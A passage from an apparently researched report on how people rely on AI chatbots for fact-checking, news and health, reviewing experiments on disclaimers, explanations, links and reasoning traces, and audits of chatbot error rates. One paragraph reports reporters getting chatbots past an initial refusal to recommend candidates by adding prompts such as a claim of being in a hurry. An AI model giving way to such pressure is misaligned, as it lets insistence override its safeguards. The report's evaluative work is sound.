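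Everything in the sunscreen chat was accurate, so a disclaimer that lowered trust would have pushed people towards under-reliance. The experiment could not test whether the disclaimer would have helped anyone reject a false answer. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments that did include errors, and found the evidence for general warnings weak and mixed. A standard ChatGPT warning did not change how readily medical students took diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

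This is to be expected when every answer carries the same notice, because the notice doesn't show which answers are wrong. More specific information looks more promising. In one study in the review, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail got better at detecting its errors and at relying on it appropriately. A fact-checker's developer could similarly warn users that the tool is poor at judging photos, without giving them reason to doubt its verdicts on official statistics. The traffic-light ratings that helped doctors in Pakistan were more specific still, since each recommendation had its own colour.

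### Explanations and links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately and together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

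| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer agreed more often when it was wrong, because the researchers chose only questions that most people had got wrong in a preliminary test. The changes from the first row are therefore more informative than the percentages. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10.

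An explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to come with a convincing explanation. To write the wrong responses, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced an explanation for all 12 questions. If a model can justify either answer, its explanation for one is little help in choosing between them. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

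A link lets readers check a model's answer against text the model didn't write. If they open it and the page is relevant, they may find an error or a good reason to accept a correct answer. Even if they don't open it, the link may make the answer look better. Participants were more confident in their final answers when there were links, even when Theta was wrong.

Participants opened at least one link on only 26% of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time and gave the right one 37% of the time. People gave the right answer 24% of the time when they didn't open the links and about 20% of the time when there were none. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

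These links were also unusually good, since all of them led to real, relevant pages that mostly seemed accurate. When Gemini invented its story about King Charles, it linked to fake news articles, which might have made a reader who opened them more likely to believe it.

With a more accurate model, explanations would look better than they do in the table. If people responded the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, they would be right about 75% of the time with explanations, 71% with links, 77% with both and 65% with the bare answer. Explanations would do better than links because nearly all of people's mistakes would come from rejecting right answers. People would probably respond differently to such a model, and these questions were unusually misleading, but the calculation shows that a remedy can look good just because the researchers made the model wrong so often.

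Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then put the country's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which is about half. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a contradiction was a reliable sign of an error. People still agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which seems sensible, although a result based on three questions may partly reflect the questions themselves.

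### Evidence next to the verdict

If people rarely open links, a developer can put the evidence on the same page. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict and certainty score, and could click to reveal two evidence documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

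Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some people apparently used the explanation as a summary of the evidence, which saves time if the explanation is accurate.

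The 38-point difference between right and wrong verdicts is much larger than any in the experiment with Theta, but the evidence may not be the main reason. Every group could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. The claims may also have been easier to judge, and participants had the cautious option of doing more research. Someone who chose that option for a right verdict had not rejected the verdict, but had given themselves extra work.

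In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true. Participants often read the evidence documents and ignored the AI's verdict, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit of five minutes per claim. Ignoring a fact-checking tool's verdict could be a good result, though, if readers reach the right conclusion from the documents.

The certainty score was less helpful. People used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so the score could not help people tell which verdicts were right. A certainty score might well be informative in ordinary use, but a developer would have to confirm this before displaying it.

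*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations with 406 people, including crowdworkers and journalists. The study used a dashboard that showed a news article and an AI system's rating of its truthfulness. One version had no explanation. Another highlighted emotional language and claims worth checking, and gave a readability score. A third gave written reasons for judging the article true or false, prepared by people from material on the fact-checking site Snopes.

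Participants found both kinds of explanation useful and easier to understand than the rating alone. The effect on accuracy is less clear: median accuracy was higher with the written reasons for both crowdworkers and journalists, but results also varied more from person to person. The paper states in one place that the explanations contributed to better performance and in another that they do not necessarily do so. Its accuracy comparison also combines correct and incorrect AI ratings, so higher accuracy could mean that people followed more correct ratings, rejected more incorrect ones, or both.

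Based on these results, a developer who relied on user ratings would probably add explanations without knowing whether they reduced errors. Users' requests may be a better guide. When Schmitt and colleagues asked how people usually judge an article's reliability, about 69% of the answers mentioned the source's reputation. Warren and colleagues hid the names of their sources, and some participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its language or its use of statistics. Statistics are a poor substitute for a source's name, because an unreliable site can publish them too.

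### Reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

Some models generate a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace can look like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, but researchers have found that it is not always a faithful one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether traces help people spot wrong answers. The participants were high school graduates in five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

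| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same number of wrong ones. They separated right from wrong as well as people who saw the two-sided arguments. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, and it increased acceptance of right ones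 by more.

The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest with the bare answer, at 47%, and lowest with two-sided arguments, at 41%. Each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements, so all these comparisons are uncertain. A difference of 7 points, such as the drop in accepted wrong answers with two-sided arguments, could easily be due to chance.

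Two-sided arguments look less attractive compared with one-sided arguments, which are closer to what chatbots normally give. Adding the case against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 11 points and of right answers by about 6. On those figures, adding it leads to more correct decisions only if the model is right less than about 64% of the time. The two-sided explanations that Si and colleagues tested had a similar trade-off, though each condition had only 16 people. When a claim is true, the case against it argues for a false belief, and some readers will accept it.

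Participants rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they could not describe how DeepSeek R1 reached it. Participants found the reasoning traces least helpful. When they did find a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Finding a trace unhelpful was only a weak sign that the answer was wrong, since the figures imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, against 45% of those with helpful ones.

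### Warm chatbots and the habit of checking

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the warm chatbot opened each answer with "Amazing question!" and added emojis, while the other gave the same information in a neutral tone. The odds that people agreed with an answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot when the answer was wrong, and about 1.9 times as high when it was right.

The paper emphasises the effect on wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant. But the estimated effects on right and wrong answers are almost the same, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked. It also did not significantly lower their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because each question had four options and people who rejected the chatbot's answer often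 chose another wrong one.

Everyone in the experiment had a web search button. 82 people visited at least one ordinary website for all six questions, while 63 never visited any, so much of the checking was not directed at the answers that needed it. Links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary websites people visited. The verification button in the health chatbot also depended on people choosing to click it, which is a weakness of any tool that leaves checking to habit.

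Checking doesn't always reveal an error either. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which search results could mislead, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer. For example, bottlenose dolphins were the first animals other than primates shown to recognise themselves in a mirror, in a 2001 study. A 2006 study of Asian elephants became better known, and several websites wrongly describe it as the first. Someone who looked up the chatbot's answer, elephants, could easily have found a page that confirmed it.

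People who consulted other AI tools did better, but this may be because they were already better at this kind of question, not because the tools helped. A given person did no better on the questions where they consulted such tools more than they usually did.

People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People more familiar with AI and chatbot terms were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less accurate when it was right. That is closer to what a good remedy would do, but it is also only a correlation, so a course in AI terms might not have the same effect. When people thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were more likely to reject its answer whether it was right or wrong, which made them slightly less accurate overall.

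Few experiments record what people do between reading an answer and accepting it. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies in their review. All of them examine reliance, six also examine verification, and only two examine skepticism. The reviewers point out that researchers often infer a change in skepticism from a change in reliance without measuring skepticism itself.

A drop in the number of readers who accept a false verdict doesn't show why a remedy worked. Suppose that after a newsroom adds links, 20 fewer readers in every 100 accept a certain false verdict. All 20 may have opened a link and found the error, in which case they would probably still accept a true verdict after checking it. Or the links may have made the verdicts seem less certain, and the same readers would now doubt true ones too. An experiment that includes both true and false verdicts can distinguish these outcomes,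 but to learn the cause, researchers also have to ask readers whether they had doubts and record which links they opened.

Blanchard and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed compared different topics within the same experiment, so these studies don't show whether people examine an answer about medicine more closely than one about, say, a hotel booking.

### Recording a judgement first

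With all the remedies so far, people judge an answer they have already seen. Alternatively, the person and the model can judge each claim separately. If they agree, the organisation accepts their verdict, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either verdict decides. *Beyond AI advice* compares this method with ordinary AI advice, using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets. The datasets cover medical images, deepfakes, online reviews and criminal rearrest, as well as the headlines from the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues. The study simulated the method by combining judgements that people had made without AI, rather than having groups work this way.

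The method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points in individual datasets and 4.45 points overall. It did about 10 points better when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, and about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong.

The table shows what happened when the first person's own judgement differed from the AI's.

| | Sided with the AI when it was right | Sided with the AI when it was wrong |
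|---|---|---|
| Person who received the AI's advice | 34% | 20% |
| Second person deciding independently | 71% | 53% |

The independent judges were only slightly better at separating right from wrong (a difference of 18 points against 14). The main change was that they sided with the AI much more often. People who received advice usually kept their original opinion, and since the AI was right in most of these disagreements, they would have done better to change it more often. So the method mostly corrects under-reliance, but it also leads people to accept more of the AI's errors.

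The method also needs people who can judge the claims fairly well. The researchers compared it with AI advice that came with an explanation in 16 conditions, and it did worse in three, all from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51% of the time on that task. A tie-breaker who is close to guessing adds very little, so the method would suit a team of editors better than two patients with no medical training.

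A very accurate model is a problem too. If each person is right with probability *h*, the model is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the method is right with probability

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with the first, and where only the model is right and the second person agrees with the model. If people are right on 70% of claims and the model on 95%, the method gives the right verdict about 89% of the time. Using the acceptance rates in the table, people who received the model's advice would be right about 79% of the time. Both are worse than the 95% from following the model every time. If people are right on 70% of claims, the method beats the model alone only when the model is right less than about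 84% of the time.

Another limit is that the method needs a second person whenever the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A newsroom could save its most experienced editor for these cases. When the researchers paired weaker judges with strong tie-breakers, accuracy was 17 points higher than when the weaker judges received AI advice.

A reader at home has no second person to ask, but could decide what they think before reading the chatbot's verdict. The averages across the ten datasets imply that the AI was wrong in about 38% of the cases where it disagreed with the person, and about 15% of the cases where they agreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that a verdict needs checking. A reader who checked only the disagreements would still miss about two-fifths of the AI's errors, because they would have made the same mistakes.

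## Audits of the chatbots people use for news and health

Most of the experiments so far used simulated chatbots or answers that researchers had chosen in advance. Auditors instead put questions to public chatbots, or to the models behind them, and score the answers. Published failure rates range from about 5% to 90%. Some chatbots fail less often than others, but much of this range comes from differences in which questions the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure.

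Audit results can also depend on how auditors reach the model. Some use an application programming interface (API), which lets developers build the model into their own software. A model reached this way may lack the instructions, search tools and safeguards that the company adds to its own app or website. Companies often cite this difference when they dispute poor audit results. The objection is reasonable in principle, but the difference doesn't always explain the errors.

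### Rumours on the day they spread

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims just before publishing its own fact-checks of them. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Gemini. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so this figure isn't a rate. It isn't a count of wrong answers either, because many entries in the list name more than one model. The list has 33 entries for mistakes made before Full Fact published its article and six for mistakes made afterwards. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication: 23 from Grok, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 from ChatGPT and 7 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all five models had answered questions about 100 claims, 12% of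 their answers would have been wrong, compared with 4% for 300 claims.

Pictures and videos account for 27 of the 33 entries. That fits Google's own test, in which leading models did far worse on questions about images than on search tasks. But Full Fact may also have checked more pictures and videos than written claims in those months, so how much harder they were can't be determined from the list.

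OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used APIs. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The newest of the three Gemini models made the fewest errors, which gives some support to Google's point about age. The retest is less convincing because Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch, when Full Fact's articles about the claims were already online for Gemini to find.

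A published article can help models answer correctly. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publication, every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair window or a miscaptioned Green Party video got it right. On the first day, before there was an article to draw on, three of the five models would have told a user that the Ryanair picture was real.

Even published corrections didn't always stop the chatbots from making errors. Two Gemini models kept describing an AI-generated image as a real image of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

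### The same questions every day

A one-off audit can't show whether a chatbot would give the same answer tomorrow. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a longer project, tackles this by asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff compared the responses with answers they had prepared, and scored them on five criteria:

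- factuality, which includes avoiding hallucinations
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency from day to day and between different wordings
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. Their most serious weakness was presenting old information as current. Several also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an error could lead a patient in England to expect the free prescriptions that patients in Wales get.

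Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) describes persistent failures by five models on facts that change over time, but Full Fact called the overall picture mixed. The benchmark scores answers on five criteria, so an accurate answer can still lose marks, for instance because it cites no source.

Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers per chatbot, which is plenty for measuring consistency. If a chatbot gets a question right nine days out of ten, an auditor who asks once will probably record a success, even though one user in ten gets the wrong answer. But 22 questions are too few to give a good estimate of how often a chatbot is wrong in general.

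### Foreign propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with the search engines they are partly replacing. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, NPR and NewsGuard wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

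In July, NewsGuard's staff typed the 30 questions into six chatbots with web access, much as a member of the public would: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and NPR called anything in between muddled.

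The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and roughly 45 of the 180 answers were muddled or wrong. Each chatbot gave only 30 answers, so a score of 75% for any one of them would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The test therefore describes the chatbots as a group better than it ranks them.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a failure only when a false story went completely unchallenged. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though this measure favors search engines because a page with one good link passes even if the user clicks on a bad one.

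The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers. Google objected that many of the failed responses still gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. Microsoft encourages users to review the sources. Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft.

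Chatbots depend on what other people have published. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it debunked one.

Counting those citations produces very different results from judging the answers. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a report in which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of responses about global conflicts. But a chatbot may cite a Russian state outlet to explain where a false story came from, and NPR would count that answer as a success if it debunked the story.

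The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. In *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the transcript of an event at the think tank FDD, a researcher describes a test in which chatbots cited more Russian propaganda each time the questions became more biased. An auditor can therefore raise or lower a chatbot's score by changing the mix of neutral and biased questions.

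Changes in how often chatbots refuse to answer make audits harder to compare over time. NewsGuard's audits found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in 2024 and 35% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that between those dates, companies made the chatbots refuse fewer questions and gave them access to the web.

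A chatbot that refuses 30 out of 100 questions and gives false answers to 18 is wrong on 26% of the questions it answers. If it later answers all 100 and gets 35 wrong, the share of all questions it gets wrong almost doubles, but its answers are only about a third more likely to be wrong. It may also give many more correct answers than before.

### Voting questions

Full Fact and NPR both started from claims that were already circulating as possible falsehoods. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test that used more ordinary questions. The researchers took these word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, according to Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google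 search features. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated something outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

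The rate varied widely between chatbots. One in three of Claude's answers about voting was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If all seven systems gave the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Most people don't divide their questions equally between seven systems, so the 13.9% average describes few voters' experience.

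Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through an API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. The comparison was internal, but it is the right way to test Anthropic's objection. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

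An API test could also miss information that a company adds only to its app. OpenAI announced on 20 October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that ChatGPT now included registration deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, which compiles them with election officials. A test from early October might also miss this information.

OpenAI also told NPR that the experiment sought "to elicit a particular response" and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This fairly describes a separate NPR test, but not the autocomplete questions. In the separate test, reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first. After a few more prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters.

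According to Gardner, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An audit that scored only completed answers would leave out these failures, even though a voter who gets no answer may miss a deadline.

### What counts as an error

Other audits of election answers reported much higher rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on another study of voting questions. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a review of 3,000 chatbot-written voter guides.

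| Reported by | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Error in a voting answer that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Gardner | Voting answer outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Nix | Voting answer incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Bloomberg Government | Election answer with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Wilkins | Basic information wrong in a voter guide | Up to 48% |
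| Bloomberg Government | Election answer that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Broader definitions of failure tend to produce higher rates. The 48% is also a maximum, so it isn't comparable with the averages. Writing a voter guide is harder than answering one question, because the chatbot has to work out which races are on a person's ballot. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) describes a Washington Post investigation that found guides with invented races, misidentified candidates and the wrong congressional districts.

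*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of six models by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, judged whether answers were clear, complete and up to date. Completeness is a particularly demanding standard. An answer could give the correct registration deadline and contain no hallucination, but still be incomplete because it left out the documents a voter needs to register.

In Forum AI's audit, 90% of the election answers failed, but only about 36% contained a factual error. If all of those were among the failures, 60% of the failures were for bias or poor sources alone. These are real faults, but a reader checking whether a claim is true could still have got the right verdict from such an answer. The 90% figure therefore doesn't support the conclusion in Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of the experts who worked with Forum AI, that chatbots get fact-checking wrong "nearly every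 time".

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public-service broadcasters, and the BBC ran the best-known audit of chatbots' answers about the news. Journalists reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in an exercise that involved 22 public-service media organisations and covered several countries and languages. Pivot to AI's *AI gets 45% of news wrong* reports that 45% of answers had at least one major issue, but only 20% had major inaccuracies, such as hallucinations or outdated information.

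The headline figure is therefore more than double the figure for accuracy problems. The journalists also judged how answers handled sources, opinion and context, and whether the answers added editorial comment. Broadcasters have good reason to care about these things, since a chatbot that attributes a false statement to the BBC can damage the BBC's reputation. They also compete with chatbots for readers, so it would help if reviewers without that interest scored a sample of the same answers.

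### Fact-checks on X

Grok and Perplexity answer fact-checking requests publicly on X, so one wrong answer can reach everyone who reads the thread. eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* reports that asking Grok whether something is true became common, and that users who did so during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan often got more falsehoods.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied these requests in 2025. Their preliminary findings show growing demand from both Republicans and Democrats, with Republicans tending to choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity. Use of Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, fell around the time the chatbots arrived. The chatbots may have replaced some of those corrections, but the fall could have other causes.

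If chatbots replaced Community Notes, the accuracy of the notes would matter as much as the accuracy of the chatbots. A wrong verdict from Grok does more harm when it replaces a correct note than when the post would otherwise have gone unchecked. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by auditing Grok alone.

In 13 of the 23 errors Full Fact lists for Grok before publication, the chatbot accepted an AI-generated or doctored picture or video as real. Full Fact tested Grok through an API without choosing a version, so the chatbot on X may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, people who ask mainly about suspicious posts will get a lot of false reassurance.

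### Health answers

Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI's experts judged more than 12,000 answers on subjects including health care, education and consumer issues. The 36% and 90% figures are for elections, though. Chatbots could do much better or worse on medicine, where the facts usually change more slowly but the right answer may depend on the patient.

DIGIT reports that Which?, a British consumer organisation, ran a similarly broad test in 2025 and found frequent factual errors and incomplete advice. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI search summaries, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity about medicine, money, law, products and travel. ChatGPT, for example, wrongly said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area. A traveller who believed this might buy a policy they didn't legally need, but an equally plain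 error about a drug could put someone in hospital. An average score across all these subjects is therefore a poor guide to medical safety.

The test of GPT-5.5 on questions about breathing problems was more useful in this respect because it looked separately at major safety errors. The voting test similarly identified errors that could mislead a voter, which made up about 42% of the inaccurate answers. A health audit could likewise have doctors judge which wrong answers would be dangerous to follow, and report how many there were.

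The doctors shouldn't know which chatbot wrote each answer, or whether a chatbot wrote it at all, because knowing the source can affect their ratings, as it did in the experiment with GPT-3. Several doctors should score each answer independently, since expert reviewers can disagree, as they did in Kenya.

Health questions that have been in the news make poor tests. By the time Illingworth tried the bromide question, news outlets had reported the case widely and warnings about bromide were easy to find, so the chatbots' good answers prove little. Google's retest of Full Fact's claims has the same weakness. A better test would use equally dangerous substitutions that no newspaper has written about.

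AI search summaries need separate audits because people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. A Washington University in St. Louis study, described by NPR, found that about one in nine factual claims in these summaries lacked support from the cited sources.

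Most of those unsupported claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction involved something made up, so an unsupported claim may be true. But a patient who wants to verify a dose has to find another source, and many people will accept the summary instead. If unsupported claims were spread randomly, a summary with five claims would have a 45% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

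### From an audit to everyday use

An audit made of hard questions can't give the error rate that an ordinary user meets. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on a share *d* of difficult questions and a share *s* of simple ones, and that a share *h* of a user's questions are difficult. The user's error rate is

*hd* + (1 − *h*)*s*.

If a chatbot is wrong on 25% of difficult questions and 2% of simple ones, someone who asks one difficult question in every 100 gets wrong answers about 2.2% of the time. For someone who asks one difficult question in every five, the rate is 6.6%. An audit that used only difficult questions would report 25% in both cases.

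Companies are therefore right that such audits exaggerate the average error rate. Anthropic, for example, told NPR that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. But people may most need a fact-checker on the rare occasions when they ask about a new rumour or an unfamiliar symptom. The error rate on difficult questions is more relevant to them than the average.

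Even a representative set of questions would not capture every user's experience, because chatbots can give different users different answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes work on this variation by researchers including Adam Berinsky of MIT, who consider it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. Most audits also leave out users' follow-up questions. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. Asking again may not work with every chatbot, as Grok's replies about the Musk photo showed.

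Audits also don't measure what people believe after reading a chatbot's answers. When NPR asked Meta AI about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it presented the story as a magazine's reporting and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would probably believe the story, while one who read to the end might not, and the audit can't show how many readers would stop early.

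The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about one in eight voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election. It also found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as people who used search engines. Chatbots can give some wrong answers and still leave people better informed on average, because most of what people read may be right. However, a single wrong date can still cause someone to miss the registration deadline.

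## Surveys of trust and reports of harm

Unlike auditors, pollsters can ask thousands of people how much they trust chatbots, but they don't know which answers those people got. Recent surveys find that many people use chatbots for news and health information without rating them as especially accurate. Far fewer cases of harm have been documented, and almost nothing is known about how common such harm is.

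### How many people ask

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. While 13% of adults used chatbots to get news, 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did.

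For its annual report on news, the Reuters Institute (2026) at the University of Oxford used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source. A third of those who used chatbots for news, or roughly 3% of everyone surveyed, had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was.

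Using AI chatbots for health is more common, but estimates for the US range from 20% to 34%. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for Pew Research Center in June. Pew's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* covers 5,111 adults surveyed the previous October. PBS describes a poll by the health policy organisation KFF, and DHInsights (2026) describes one by West Health and Gallup.

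| Source | Date of survey | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | October 2025 | Getting health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| DHInsights | Late 2025 | Using chatbots as a source of information | 25% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Ever using chatbots to get medical advice | 20% |
| PBS | February 2026 | Seeking health information from AI in the past year | About 3 in 10 |
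| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Ever using chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

Two of these polls from the same month differ by about ten points, so the wording probably matters more than the date. "Medical advice" sounds more serious than "health information", and a list of eight reasons may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. Chatbots mostly supplement doctors, since about 8 in 10 adults in the KFF poll had also sought health information from a professional.

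### Trust among users and non-users

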